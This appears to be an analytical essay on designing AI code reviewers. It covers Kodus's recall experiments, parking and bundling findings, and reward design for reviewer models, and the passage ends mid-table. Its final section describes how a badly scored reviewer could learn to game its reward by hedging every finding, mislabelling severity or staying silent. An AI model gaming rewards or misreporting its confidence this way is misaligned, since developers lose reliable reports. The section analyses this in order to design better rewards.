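Kodus, which sells an AI review tool, tested its reviewer on 136 known bugs from five repositories. Unusually, *We ran 20 experiments to improve AI code review recall* reports both how many of those bugs the finder raised and how many reached the developer after filtering. Kodus appears to count any finding that matches none of the known bugs as a false positive, so some of these may be real bugs.

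The verifier treated uncertainty as evidence that a finding was wrong. In one run it dropped seven serious findings, including a race condition, in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Kodus then required the verifier to have a concrete reason to reject a finding, which roughly doubled recall among the delivered comments. The change also let more false findings through, although Kodus doesn't report how many. The verifier had also rejected some claims about the code's behaviour as "opinion", and correcting this recovered eight more findings.

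The old rule would have suppressed the hospital assistant's objection about dates, because no verifier can confirm it without the study protocol, even though at 30% it is well worth raising. The new rule would let it through, along with any 5% suspicion that the verifier couldn't disprove. A verifier could avoid both errors by giving each unresolved finding a revised probability, which the system could compare with a threshold based on how much harm each kind of error would do.

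Kodus's tool lost some bugs even after they passed verification. GitHub attaches review comments to changed lines, and the tool silently discarded findings that it could not match to one. Fixing this recovered 11 real bugs in one evaluation. Anthropic's service reduces this risk by listing every finding in a separate summary, which remains available if GitHub rejects a comment. In another Kodus run, the finder raised ten findings, but the developer received an empty review, which looks the same as a clean one. The model that assigned severity had failed, so every finding got the default label of "medium", while the tool was set to deliver only "high".

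Making the finder search harder was of little use without a better filter. In one test, Kodus pushed Gemini Flash to inspect more of each pull request. The model raised 53% of the known bugs, up from 37%, but the number delivered to the developer fell from 34 to 31. That drop could be chance, since results varied by about six bugs between runs. The cost per pull request rose from about $0.29 to $0.45.

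Running the finder several times and combining the results raised the number of known bugs found from 72 to 84, but it also raised false positives from 170 to 328. The extra runs added 170 findings, of which only 12, or 7%, matched a known bug. With the checking times from the hospital example, passing all of these extra findings to the developer would save time overall only if catching a bug saved more than about 405 minutes, or nearly seven hours. Kodus did not make this the default, but later offered it as an option for users who accept more false positives.

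### Votes and tests

Kodus also had several verifiers try to refute each finding and kept or dropped it by majority vote. The vote reduced the number of real bugs reported from 83 to 52 and false positives from 294 to 159, so precision rose only from 22% to 25%. It removed 31 real bugs, while dropping the same number of findings at random would have removed about 37. The verifiers therefore did little better than chance at choosing what to drop, perhaps because they had the same context and tools and shared the same blind spots.

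Much larger majorities can be wrong. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously agreed that the encryption software OpenSSL had a security flaw. A single test of the software's behaviour showed that the flaw did not exist. The agents' agreement added almost no evidence because they were all judging the same plausible argument.

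A filter can run such tests automatically. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026), when a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, the filter ran both versions against a set of tests and used the results to revise the verdict. In one setting, the share of correct programs that the model rejected fell from about 71% to 23%. But the filter could use the benchmark's own tests, and a reviewer of new code often won't have tests that good.

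A team can also require evidence without running any code. Anthropic suggests requiring any claim about how code behaves to cite a specific line of source code, so that the reviewer doesn't infer behaviour from a function's name. This suits claims that can be checked by reading the code. Requiring proof for every finding would repeat Kodus's original mistake, because questions about a program's design or its author's intentions often have no line to cite.

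## Parking a concern for a later review

Some findings that no verifier can settle today will be easy to settle next week, once a document arrives or a long test finishes. Instead of raising or dropping such a finding, a reviewer can park it, in four steps:

1. Record the concern with its context: where it is, which version of the work it applies to, how likely and how harmful it is, and what evidence would settle it.
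2. Name the event or date that will bring it back.
3. When that comes, examine the concern again in the current version of the work.
4. Close it and give the reason, or raise it with the reader.

For the hospital script, the record could state the doubt about the dates, its probability and its consequences, and end, "Check this when the protocol arrives, and in any case before the tables go to the committee." The record has to make sense on its own because a language model has no access to an earlier session except through its notes, and the analyst may have moved on to other work.

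Waiting lets the analyst keep working and may bring better evidence. If the protocol is in the project by then, the assistant could perhaps answer its own question and close the concern without involving the analyst. But the analyst may meanwhile build more tables on the wrong group of patients, or forget why the script uses visits. If the concern is correct and nobody returns to it, the flaw is missed even though a file describes it.

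### When parking pays

Suppose that parking the concern about dates saves the analyst 15 minutes of interruption compared with objecting at once. If the flaw is real and nobody returns to it, the analyst loses the 120 minutes that an early fix would have saved. With *I* for the interruption avoided, *S* for the saving from a fix, *p* for the probability that the flaw is real and *q* for the chance that nobody returns, parking beats objecting if

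*I* > *pqS*

The right-hand side is 0.3 × 120 × *q*, or 36*q* minutes, so parking is worthwhile only if *q* is below 15/36, or about 0.42. For a flaw that would take up 600 minutes at the same probability, the limit falls to 0.08. The rule slightly favours objecting because it ignores the checking time saved when a concern is forgotten.

The reviewer could also ask the short question, "Did you mean to select by visit date?", instead of parking the concern. With the earlier figures, asking that question gained eight minutes more than a full objection. Parking gains more than the question only if *q* is below 0.19.

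All of this assumes that a fix takes no longer later than it does now. If the delay adds *G* minutes to the repair, even a concern that somebody returns to has a price, and the condition becomes

*I* > *p*[*qS* + (1 − *q*)*G*]

| Extra repair time caused by the delay | Parking pays if the chance that nobody returns is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.42 |
| 20 minutes | 0.30 |
| 40 minutes | 0.13 |
| 50 minutes or more | never |

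New evidence has the opposite effect. If the protocol cuts the check from ten minutes to two, parking saves 23 minutes instead of 15. If repair time also stays the same, the limit rises from 0.42 to 0.64.

### Waiting for a natural break

The 15 minutes is an assumption, and research on interruptions supports it only for some readers. Iqbal and Bailey's *Oasis* cites several studies in which people took 10 to 25 minutes to resume their work after an interruption. The delay can be far shorter in the laboratory. In Iqbal and Bailey's *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments*, 12 people planned routes, edited documents and sorted e-mail, and the experimenters interrupted them with a news article to title. People took 2.1 seconds to resume after an interruption at a moment of low mental effort, such as between the last edit and saving the file, 5.7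 seconds at random moments, and 6.7 seconds at the worst moments, such as between placing the cursor and typing.

These people had short tasks and instructions to finish quickly, so they had little to lose track of. An analyst deep in a difficult calculation may well lose 15 minutes, while one who has just finished a table may lose almost nothing. In the second case, *I* is close to zero and the assistant has little reason to park a concern.

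A reviewer can often get much of the benefit of parking a concern by waiting a few minutes. Under a policy called bounded deferral, a system holds an alert while the user is busy and delivers it when the user becomes free or at a fixed time limit, whichever comes first. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani studied this policy in *Balancing Awareness and Interruption* and recorded 4,803 busy spells among 113 colleagues. The average spell lasted 43 seconds, and the great majority ended within a minute or two.

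Horvitz and his co-authors also calculated how a four-minute limit would have changed a week of e-mail alerts for two of their colleagues. The number arriving at busy times would have fallen from 20 to 4 for one person and from 80 to zero for the other. Neither colleague used the policy that week, and "busy" was defined by each user's own rules about computer activity and conversation. *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, by Achloptas and Horvitz, treats the choice of time limit as a problem in decision theory.

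Iqbal and Bailey's system, Oasis, detects natural breaks of three sizes. For a programmer, switching from editing to compiling is a small break, moving to another file is a medium one, and leaving the program for a media player is a large one. In their earlier experiments, interruptions were less disruptive at larger breaks. In Iqbal and Bailey (2007), *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, delivering notifications at breaks also reduced frustration and reaction time, although the software was worse than expected at telling the sizes apart. An AI code reviewer has less to infer, because it can detect when the programmer commits a change or opens a pull request.

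A delay of minutes hardly gives anyone time to forget. The risk comes with concerns parked for days or months.

### How often anyone returns

Facebook's first attempt to use Infer, a static analysis tool, suggests that a separate list of problems can be nearly useless. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) reports that the team ran Infer every night on the whole Android codebase and assigned 20 to 30 of the issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none. When the team had Infer comment on new code changes during review instead, developers fixed over 70% of the issues. The analysis and its rate of false alarms, which the team put below 20%, were the same in both cases.

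The nightly list and the review comments differed in more than timing, though. The list covered old code, some of it written by people who had left the company, while the comments covered code the developer had just written. Facebook's developers blamed both the effort of switching to another problem and the doubtful relevance of the old issues. A parked concern that goes back to its original author still makes them return to old work, but it avoids much of the relevance problem, so *q* need not be as close to 1 as the nightly list suggests.

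A list of concerns saved for later may work better when someone is responsible for going through it. Facebook's security engineers can search and sort alarms from another tool, Zoncolan, outside code review, and they create tasks for product teams when an alarm matters. People act on more than 80% of Zoncolan's reports, but that figure combines these alarms with those the engineers see during review, so it is only suggestive.

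Programmers park their own concerns in comments such as "TODO: fix this properly". Researchers call these notes self-admitted technical debt, meaning shortcuts that programmers admit will make later work harder. Melin, Eisty and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Scientific Software*, followed such notes in nine projects. Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif (2026), in *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software*, compared 477 repositories of three kinds. Zampetti, Serebrenik and Di Penta (2018), in *Was Self-Admitted Technical Debt Removal a real Removal?*, examined more closely five Java projects from an earlier study, Maldonado, Abdalkareem and colleagues' *An Empirical Study On the Removal of Self-Admitted Technical Debt*. The times in the last row come from that earlier study.

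| Software | Notes that developers removed | Median time in place |
|---|---|---|
| Nine scientific projects | 38% | 279 days |
| 159 repositories for language-model software | 49% | 553 days |
| 159 repositories for other machine learning | 54% | 401 days |
| 159 other repositories | 56% | 776 days |
| Five Java projects | 60% | 18 to 172 days, depending on the project |

The times are not strictly comparable, because Selvanayagam and colleagues' method accounts for notes that are still in place, while Melin and colleagues' figure, an average of the nine projects' medians, leaves them out. The share of notes that developers removed also varied widely between projects, at 15% in VisIt and 59% in Spack, both scientific projects. Among the nine, the share tended to be smaller in projects with more code per contributor, as one would expect if *q* depends on whether anyone has time to look.

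Developers often remove a note without fixing the problem it describes. Maipradit, Treude and colleagues (2019), in *Wait For It*, examined a sample of removals from the same five Java projects. In 166 of the 286 genuine removals (58%), the change did not fix the problem. Often the developer had deleted the note along with the code around it. If that sample is typical, only about a quarter of all the notes in those projects led to a fix.

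For the Java projects, the chance that nobody deals with a parked concern would then be about 0.75. If every removal counts as a success, because deleted code can do no more harm, the chance falls to 0.40, just under the limit of 0.42. In the scientific projects it is 0.62 even on that generous count, so a reviewer there should not leave a concern like the one about dates in a comment and rely on someone noticing it.

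These figures probably overstate how often serious doubts are left unresolved. Of the notes that Maipradit and colleagues classified, 44% asked for missing functions and 17% for tidier code, and developers may have been right to leave many of these. Only 15% asked for clarification, like the assistant's question about dates, and 4% described bugs. Some of the newer notes will also disappear in time. The software that finds the notes also makes mistakes. Selvanayagam and colleagues read 377 comments that it had picked out and found that 166 did not admit a shortcut.

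Problems can also disappear without anyone having parked them. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) tracked issues that AI coding assistants had introduced into public repositories and found that 22.7% were still there in the latest version. Nearly nine in ten of the issues concerned style or maintainability, and ordinary rewriting may have removed many of them. A team that counts how many parked concerns have disappeared could therefore be measuring how fast its code changes.

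The project history seldom shows why a note was removed. Developers acknowledged the removal in only 8% of the commit messages that Zampetti and colleagues studied. The last of the four steps is therefore to record a reason when closing a concern. A reviewer that finds the line gone can then write "code deleted", which leaves open whether the original suspicion was right and whether earlier results depended on that code.

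### What brings a concern back

Maldonado and colleagues found that most removed notes were removed by the people who had written them, usually while fixing bugs or adding features. Removal therefore seems to depend largely on people remembering their notes or coming across them by chance. A note from an AI reviewer has no human author to remember it, so it needs an explicit trigger and a person or program responsible for acting on it.

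Some programmers do name a trigger, in notes that Maipradit and colleagues call "on hold". In one from the Apache Camel project, the programmer wrote that a block of copied code can be removed if another project fixes a certain bug or changes a certain method. Only 5% of the notes in their sample were mainly about waiting for something. They trained a program to recognise on-hold notes. Given one random note that was on hold and one that was not, it would rank the on-hold note higher 83% of the time. It also correctly identified 90% of the specific conditions.

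After a condition has been recognised, something still has to check whether it has been met. Selvanayagam and colleagues give the example of a note to remove some code "once accelerate is updated", where accelerate is a software library. They also describe notes that stayed in place after the work was complete. An AI reviewer could avoid missing the condition by storing it in a form that a program can test, such as "a file named protocol exists", and running the test each day.

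A concern parked until some event also needs a review date, because the event may never happen. Anthropic's "Pre-existing" label, for instance, has no date for looking at the bug again.

Radiologists can defer a concern about a mammogram by classifying a finding as "probably benign", which in the American College of Radiology's reporting system means a chance of cancer of no more than 2%. The patient usually returns for another image after six months instead of having an immediate biopsy. If the finding has grown or changed, a biopsy may follow. If it stays the same through further checks, typically over about two years, the radiologist can reclassify it as benign.

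The second image provides evidence that further study of the first could not, and the patient leaves with a date for it. A concern with a 30% chance of being real would never qualify for this delay in a clinic, because a missed cancer matters far more than two hours of an analyst's time. The delay also works only if patients come back, so a clinic needs a way to notice and contact those who don't. A review tool similarly needs a way to notice and follow up on concerns whose review dates have passed.

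### Whether repairs get harder

Software engineers have long believed that *G* is large. A widely copied chart from 1981 shows the cost of fixing a flaw in a large project rising about a hundredfold before the software reaches its users. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested this belief in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, using 171 projects from 2006 to 2014. Developers had logged the stage at which each defect entered the work, the stage at which they removed it and the time they spent.

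The table compares the median repair time at the first review with the longest median at any later stage. The last column uses the difference as *G* from the example about dates.

| Where the flaw arose | First review | Slowest later stage | Parking pays if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 8 minutes | 24 minutes | 0.33 |
| Requirements | 13 minutes | 33 minutes | 0.30 |
| Design | 11 minutes | 17 minutes | 0.39 |
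| Code | 10 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.39 |

Only the threefold rise for planning flaws was statistically significant. Menzies and colleagues conclude that there is no general delayed-issue effect, and the data show nothing close to a hundredfold increase. But repair times varied so widely that a moderate increase could have gone undetected. The slowest tenth of requirements flaws took at least 42 minutes to repair at the first review and at least 126 minutes in system testing.

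Conditions in the projects were also favourable to late repairs. Half lasted 61 days or less, and the records stop before delivery. All the teams used a method with frequent early reviews, and two of the researchers worked at the institute that developed it. If a concern waits a few weeks in a project like these, the chance that nobody returns to it matters more than the increase in repair time. That may not be true over several years. Selvanayagam and colleagues found that developers removed fewer than 5% of the first notes in each file, and suspect that later code had come to depend on the shortcuts those notes marked.

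Repair time also leaves out the damage a flaw does before anyone fixes it. Changing the date field in the hospital script takes about as long in March as in January, but the committee may have acted on the wrong tables in February.

### Concerns that cannot wait

In research, the harm from delay often jumps at a single step. Suppose a reviewer suspects that a filter is dropping valid records from the data for a long training run. The fix is one line before the run, but afterwards somebody has to repeat the run, which takes two working days (960 minutes) of their time and adds to the computing bill. If the check takes ten minutes and a false alarm takes 20, the earlier formula gives a threshold of 30/980, so the reviewer should object before the run if the probability is above about 3%. At that probability, parking the concern until after the run would save 15 minutes of interruption but lose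 29 on average, even if somebody were certain to return to it.

Some steps can't be redone later. If a trial treats all its patients, the researchers can't afterwards create an untreated control group from them. If a survey omits a question, the researchers may not be able to reach the same people again, and those they do reach may answer differently. Once a team has tuned a model on its test data, those data no longer give an independent measure of performance. A script that overwrites the only copy of the raw measurements also causes a permanent loss.

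A doubtful sentence in the discussion section can wait until the next draft. A missing analysis can also wait if it uses data the team has already saved and nobody is about to publish or act on the result. The reviewer can collect minor points like these and send them to the author as a single list.

A reviewer can park a concern about an irreversible step, as long as it raises the concern before that step. The reviewer of the training run could hold its objection while the engineer writes the configuration, then raise it when the engineer submits the job. A team could also have the scheduler refuse to start a job while such a concern is open. Like the hard stops on the most dangerous drug combinations, this block would have to be rare, or engineers would soon look for a way to close concerns without reading them.

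## Bundling minor issues

Because the reader of a bundled list stops work only once, a nit that isn't worth raising alone can be worth including with others.

### One interruption for many findings

Suppose that, as in the parking example, the hospital analyst takes 15 minutes to stop for a comment and get back to work. Checking each nit takes another minute and saves five if the nit is real. If 80% of the reviewer's nits are real, each one saves an average of 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 3 minutes, not counting the interruption. Raising a single nit therefore loses 12 minutes, while raising *n* nits together saves 3*n* − 15. Five nits break even, and ten save 15 minutes.

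The table shows how many of the nits have to be real for a list to be worth sending.

| Nits delivered together | Interruption per nit | Share that must be real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 minutes | Never worth it |
| 5 | 3 minutes | 80% |
| 10 | 1.5 minutes | 50% |
| 20 | 45 seconds | 35% |
| Any number, if the analyst has already stopped | None | 20% |

The last row applies when an important finding has already interrupted the analyst, or when the analyst opens the review at a convenient moment. Even a single nit is then worth adding, and bundling saves much less time. Bundling also doesn't make a nit worth including if it takes longer to check than it saves. If the misspelt label takes ten minutes to check, adding it to a list of 20 still loses at least five minutes.

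Bundling can also reduce the work of making repairs. Tidyverse's *Writing review comments* explains that an author on GitHub can commit several suggested edits together, so the project's tests need to run only once. If the findings all repeat one issue, the author also has only one decision to make. Since May 2026, GitHub Copilot's reviewer has suggested a better variable name once instead of everywhere the name occurs (GitHub (2026)). GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* adds that authors can apply the fixes for a whole class of issues in one batch.

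### Lists, counts and caps

Human reviewers often start a small comment with "Nit:". Google's *How to write code review comments* recommends this prefix for minor things that the author should technically do, "Optional" for ideas that aren't required, and "FYI" for thoughts about future work. Without such labels, authors may take every comment as mandatory. The "Nit:" prefix helps the author decide more quickly how to handle each comment, but the author still gets a separate comment for each nit.

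AI review tools can put minor findings in one place. Kukreja (2026), in *What happens to explainability after trust is earned*, describes CodeRabbit's Quiet mode, which posts line comments only for the findings most likely to matter. The rest go into collapsed sections of the review summary. Kukreja argues that new users need to see every finding to learn how good the tool is, while teams that already trust it mostly need help with priorities. The review tool Qodo can also keep less severe findings out of the line comments, but it always includes them in the summary (Qodo's *Severity thresholds*).

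A collapsed section keeps all its contents, but the author has to open it to read them. Kukreja gives no figures on how often developers do. In the test of probability words in intelligence reports, fewer than half of the people given a link to the definitions clicked on it. In *ci*, Larsen changed the CodeRabbit settings for the mathematical library Eigen, removing two parts of the tool's summary to reduce noise and displaying another part in full so that reviewers would see it.

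A cap limits how many findings the author receives. In its sample instructions for Claude's code reviews, Anthropic allows at most five nits per review and has the reviewer mention the others only as a count, such as "plus 12 similar items". The author then knows that there is more to tidy up, but not what or where. If there are only nits, the summary opens with "No blocking issues". A team can also ask for an opening tally, such as "2 factual, 4 style", so the author knows what kind of work is coming.

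Google's Gemini Code Assist has an optional cap on comments of every kind, which is off by default (Google's *Customize Gemini Code Assist behavior in GitHub*). This is riskier than a cap on nits, because it could drop a serious finding unless the tool posts the most serious ones first. The developers of Bazel, a software build tool, leave the number unlimited and have Gemini show only critical comments.

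Anthropic caps nits at five because people can polish prose and configuration files forever. The cap looks wasteful in the calculation above, where the sixth nit is worth three minutes, just like the fifth. But if the reviewer lists the most useful nits first, each will be worth less than the one before, and the best place to stop is where the next nit would take longer to check than it saves on average. A fixed cap is cruder, but the reviewer doesn't have to estimate that point. Anthropic does not say how it chose five, and in a separate guide it has a team's technical lead adjust the cap once a month.

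A cap can also undo the benefit of bundling if the tool reviews the code again after every change. Reporting twenty nits together gains 45 minutes, but reporting them five at a time over four rounds gains nothing, because the author stops work four times. To prevent this, Anthropic also suggests that the reviewer post only Important findings after the first review. A team that adopts both rules will fix at most five nits per pull request, and the author may never learn about the others.

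### Evidence from phones and pull requests

The best experiment on bundling messages used phone notifications. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned 237 people in India to receive their notifications as usual, every hour, three times a day or never. Every evening for two weeks, participants rated their day on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings.

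| Notifications arrived | Interrupted | Productive | Stressed | Missing important notifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As usual | 2.86 | 4.37 | 2.81 | 2.74 |
| Every hour | 2.39 | 4.71 | 2.64 | 3.23 |
| Three times a day | 2.32 | 4.94 | 2.42 | 3.62 |
| Never | 2.07 | 4.50 | 2.94 | 3.47 |

People who got their notifications in three batches a day felt more productive and less stressed than people who got them as usual. Hourly batches made people feel less interrupted but had no other significant effect. Batch size may partly explain the difference. Fitz and colleagues cite an average of more than 60 notifications a day, which would put about four in each hourly batch and 20 in each of the three daily batches. In the calculation for the analyst, 20 nits are enough to justify an interruption, but four are not.

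One drawback of batching was that people who got three batches a day worried more about missing something important, even though they could open any app whenever they liked. The worry was reasonable, because the researchers' software held back urgent messages along with trivial ones. A reviewer can avoid this by raising important findings at once and bundling only the minor ones. The ratings are self-reported, and the analysis leaves out 108 people who completed too few of the surveys. *For whom and under what circumstances does email message batching work?* describes the evidence on batching e-mail as mixed.

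In code review, developers have rarely acted on comments that cover a lot of code at once. In *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) studied 16 AI review tools on GitHub. Developers acted on 6.5% and 19.2% of the comments from two tools that commented on particular blocks of code, but on only 0.9% and 4.2% of those from two tools that reviewed a whole file in one comment. They acted on one of 30 comments that each covered an entire pull request, and only in part. A comment counted as a success if the developer followed any one of its suggestions, which should have favoured comments with many suggestions.

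This doesn't show that bundling made developers ignore good suggestions, because the tools used different prompts. The prompt for the most popular whole-file tool just asked for a brief review, and about 40% of that tool's comments contained no specific suggestion. The tools also ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old. But developers reading whole-file comments had to work out which lines each suggestion referred to, and a bundled list can avoid that by giving a location for every item.

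Length alone seems to matter little. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, analysed 54,713 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex. The median length was 356 characters for comments that developers accepted and 405 for the others, a difference the researchers call negligible. Including an edit that the author could apply directly made more difference. Developers accepted 75.5% of comments with one and 64.6% of those without. "Accepted" mostly means that somebody marked the discussion as resolved, which *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) warns is not the same as fixing the problem. An author facing 20 nits may well mark them all as resolved to clear the page.

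Evidence on the number of comments is weaker still. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) examined 98 abandoned pull requests that only AI tools had reviewed, using keywords to identify comments about substantial problems, such as crashes, security holes or poor performance. The reviews with the highest share of such comments mostly had only one to three comments in total, while those with the lowest share had between one and eight. Chowdhury and Ferdous conclude that good reviews are concise, but the share in a review with one comment can only be 0% or 100%, so short reviews would be common at both extremes by chance.

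Sun and colleagues found that developers were somewhat more likely to act on an AI comment when the pull request already contained a lot of comment text, possibly because busy discussions attract more attention. Measuring the benefit of bundling would require sending the same minor issues one at a time to some authors and as a list to others, and none of these studies did that.

### Five anomalies with one cause

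Bundling works well for unrelated nits. But several small anomalies may all result from one serious fault, and an author who reads them as separate nits could easily miss it.

Suppose the assistant notices five oddities in the hospital data. The patient total is slightly higher than last year's, a few ages differ by a year between tables, one clinic has no visits in March, some postcodes are blank, and several test results have Sunday dates. Each has an innocent explanation, but each would also be twice as likely if the script were attaching some records to the wrong patients. Without these oddities, the assistant would give that fault a 2% chance.

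A probability of 2% is odds of 1 to 49. Each clue doubles the odds, so after five clues the odds are 32 to 49, a probability of 32/81, or about 40%. The last column of the table uses the earlier figures for a flaw worth 120 minutes.

| Clues | Probability of the fault | Average gain from objecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | −27 minutes |
| 1 | 4% | −25 minutes |
| 2 | 8% | −19 minutes |
| 3 | 14% | −10 minutes |
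| 4 | 25% | 4 minutes |
| 5 | 40% | 25 minutes |

A reviewer that judges five oddities separately, and sees a 4% chance of a serious fault in each, files them all as nits. A cap on nits could then leave some of them reported only as a count. The risk of missing a serious fault is greater when several agents split the search, as in Anthropic's service, because each agent might see only some of the five clues.

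The 40% assumes that the five clues are independent once we know whether the fault exists, so that seeing one doesn't change the probability of the others. If the same dozen bad rows produced all five, they are little more evidence than a single clue, and the probability stays near 4%.

The reviewer also has to count the checks that found nothing odd. Suppose each check turns up an oddity 60% of the time if the fault exists and 30% of the time if it doesn't. A clean result then multiplies the odds of a fault by 40/70. If the assistant ran ten checks and five came back clean, those five lower the probability from 40% to just under 4%. Anyone who searches a large dataset for long enough will find five oddities, so a reviewer that counts only oddities will keep finding serious faults that don't exist.

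The remedy is to group findings by suspected cause before sorting them by severity. Copilot's grouping wouldn't do this, because it combines findings that look alike, and a blank postcode looks nothing like a test result from a Sunday. The reviewer would go through all the nits, including those beyond the cap, and look for a single fault that would explain several of them. If that fault is likely enough to be worth an objection, the reviewer would raise it as a separate finding and cite those nits as evidence.

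A language model can probably invent a story that connects any five oddities, so the suspected cause should also predict something the reviewer has not yet looked at. If a script attaches records to the wrong patients, some patients should have test results from hospitals they never visited. The reviewer may be able to check this itself. If not, it could write, "Matching some records to the wrong patients would explain all five oddities. I think there is about a 40% chance that the script did this. Comparing 20 patients' data with the original records should settle it."

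### A serious finding in a minor list

A single finding can also end up in the wrong list. In Anthropic's example of a review for an insurance company, the only nit is that no test covers a paid claim with no expected date. If the code handles such claims correctly, this is a small gap in the tests. If it fails on them, the review has noted the missing test but missed a bug that customers will run into.

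Even rare mistakes of this kind add up in a long list. If each of 20 nits has a 2% chance of being a serious flaw, the list has a 33% chance of containing at least one. If missing a serious flaw loses the author 120 minutes, skipping the list loses 48 minutes on average. Spending a minute on each item takes 20 minutes, so checking the list is worthwhile if the author would recognise at least 42% of the serious flaws, even if the real nits are worth nothing.

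An author who has just read "No blocking issues" has little reason to open the collapsed sections. In CodeRabbit's Quiet mode, those sections can also include findings that the tool rates critical or major but unlikely to affect the pull request much. CodeRabbit groups these separately from minor findings, but an author who assumes that everything collapsed is trivial will miss them.

As with severity labels, stating each item's possible consequence helps the author spot items wrongly classed as minor. "No test for paid claims without a date; if this case fails, the customer sees an error page" takes a few seconds longer to read than "missing test", but an author who knows that such claims are common will realise the problem isn't minor. If the reviewer can't tell whether a finding is minor, it should raise the finding separately, since the author is unlikely to look for it in a list of typos.

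## Training a reviewer to grade its objections honestly

Labels help the reader only if the reviewer uses them honestly. Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each output and training makes high-scoring outputs more common. If the score is badly designed, this training teaches the reviewer to hedge instead of labelling its objections honestly.

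### How a reward can teach hedging

Suppose a developer trains a reviewer on work whose flaws are already known. The developer makes the penalty for a false objection much smaller if the reviewer marked it as low-confidence, to encourage the reviewer to admit doubt. The developer also gives full marks for a real flaw mentioned at any confidence, to discourage the reviewer from missing flaws. The table shows the points for each choice and the average score for findings with three probabilities of being real.

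| Reviewer's choice | Points if real | Points if not | Average at 0.9 | Average at 0.4 | Average at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise it, high confidence | 10 | −10 | 8 | −2 | −9 |
| Raise it, low confidence | 10 | −1 | 8.9 | 3.4 | −0.45 |
| Stay silent | −10 | 0 | −9 | −4 | −0.5 |

The low-confidence label scores best at all three probabilities, so the reviewer from the earlier examples, with ten findings at 0.9, 30 at 0.4 and 60 at 0.05, would score highest by labelling all 100 low-confidence. Its reader would get 24 real flaws and 76 false objections, with no indication of which to check first.

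The developer can fix this by giving less credit for a real flaw that the reviewer marked as low-confidence. If such a flaw earns 4 points instead of 10, the reviewer scores best by marking a finding as high-confidence when the probability that it is real is above 0.6, marking it as low-confidence between 0.07 and 0.6, and leaving it out below that. The reviewer would then mark 10 findings as high and 30 as low, and leave out the other 60. But the developer has to work out suitable points for every label, which becomes awkward if the reviewer can state any percentage.

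### Scoring rules that favour the true probability

A scoring rule is proper if stating one's true probability gives the best average score. The Brier score has this property. Suppose a finding has a probability *p* of being real and the reviewer labels it *q*. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the finding is real and *q*² if it is not, so the average penalty is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *q*² − 2*pq* + *p* = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

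The reviewer's label doesn't affect the last term, and the first term is zero only when *q* = *p*. If the chance that the hospital script uses the wrong date is 30%, an honest label has an average penalty of 0.21. A label of 10% raises the average to 0.25, and a label of 90% raises it to 0.57.

Squaring the error matters. If the penalty were the plain difference between the label and the outcome, it would average *p* + *q*(1 − 2*p*), or 0.3 + 0.4*q* for the date. That is lowest when *q* is zero, so the reviewer would learn to label a 30% doubt as zero. *ProCrit* (2026) uses a linear reward of this kind, which favours scores of 0 or 1 over honest ones in between, to train a critic that scores another model's reasoning about sarcasm.

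A proper scoring rule alone gives the reviewer no reason to look for flaws. Every reported finding risks a penalty, so an empty review gets a perfect score.

### Adding the value of the finding

One remedy is to reward each finding by what it is worth to the reader, then subtract a Brier penalty for the label. In the hospital example, a correct objection to the date saves 110 minutes after the check, and a wrong one loses 30. If the penalty is 20 times the squared error, an honest reviewer's average reward for objecting is

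140*p* − 30 − 20*p*(1 − *p*)

An honest label is still the reviewer's best choice, because the label affects only the penalty. Objecting is better than staying silent when *p* is above 0.24, a slightly stricter threshold than the original 0.21. But if the developer sets the multiplier to 140 to emphasize calibration, the threshold rises to 0.46, and the reviewer learns to stay silent about a 30% chance that the date is wrong.

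This reward accounts for severity through the minutes saved. The developer can also make the label's penalty proportional to those minutes, so that a misleading label on a serious flaw is penalized more than one on a typo. A proper score stays proper when multiplied by a positive weight, as long as the reviewer can't influence the weight.

If an objection's weight comes from the reviewer's own severity label, the reviewer can raise its score by mislabelling severity. Suppose it is 90% sure it has found a misspelling. Checking takes ten minutes, a correct objection saves five, and a false alarm wastes another 20. At one point per minute, and leaving aside the small penalty for the confidence label, reporting the misspelling as a nit loses an average of 7.5 points, while reporting it as a 120-minute flaw gains 96. The reviewer would learn to call typos critical. It could also learn to call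 a serious but doubtful flaw minor, because a lower severity label shrinks the penalty for a poor confidence label.

The severity ratings used in training therefore have to come from another source, such as experts or records of how long each flaw took to repair. Experts often disagree about severity, as did the scientists who rated criticisms of papers, but averaging several ratings removes much of the random disagreement. Predictable mistakes are more dangerous because the reviewer can learn to exploit them. For example, if raters mark anything described as a security problem as critical, the reviewer can learn to describe ordinary bugs that way.

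### Models trained to state their confidence

The best-known reward of this type comes from Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to answer questions and state its confidence in each answer. The model earned one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one, and in both cases lost the squared error of its confidence. If the model states a confidence equal to *p*, the probability that its answer is right, its average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that this reward favours both accuracy and calibration.

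They tested it on a modified version of HotpotQA. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs, and they removed one or both of those paragraphs from some questions. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on this version and on six datasets that the model had not trained on.

| Training reward | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
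| Correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
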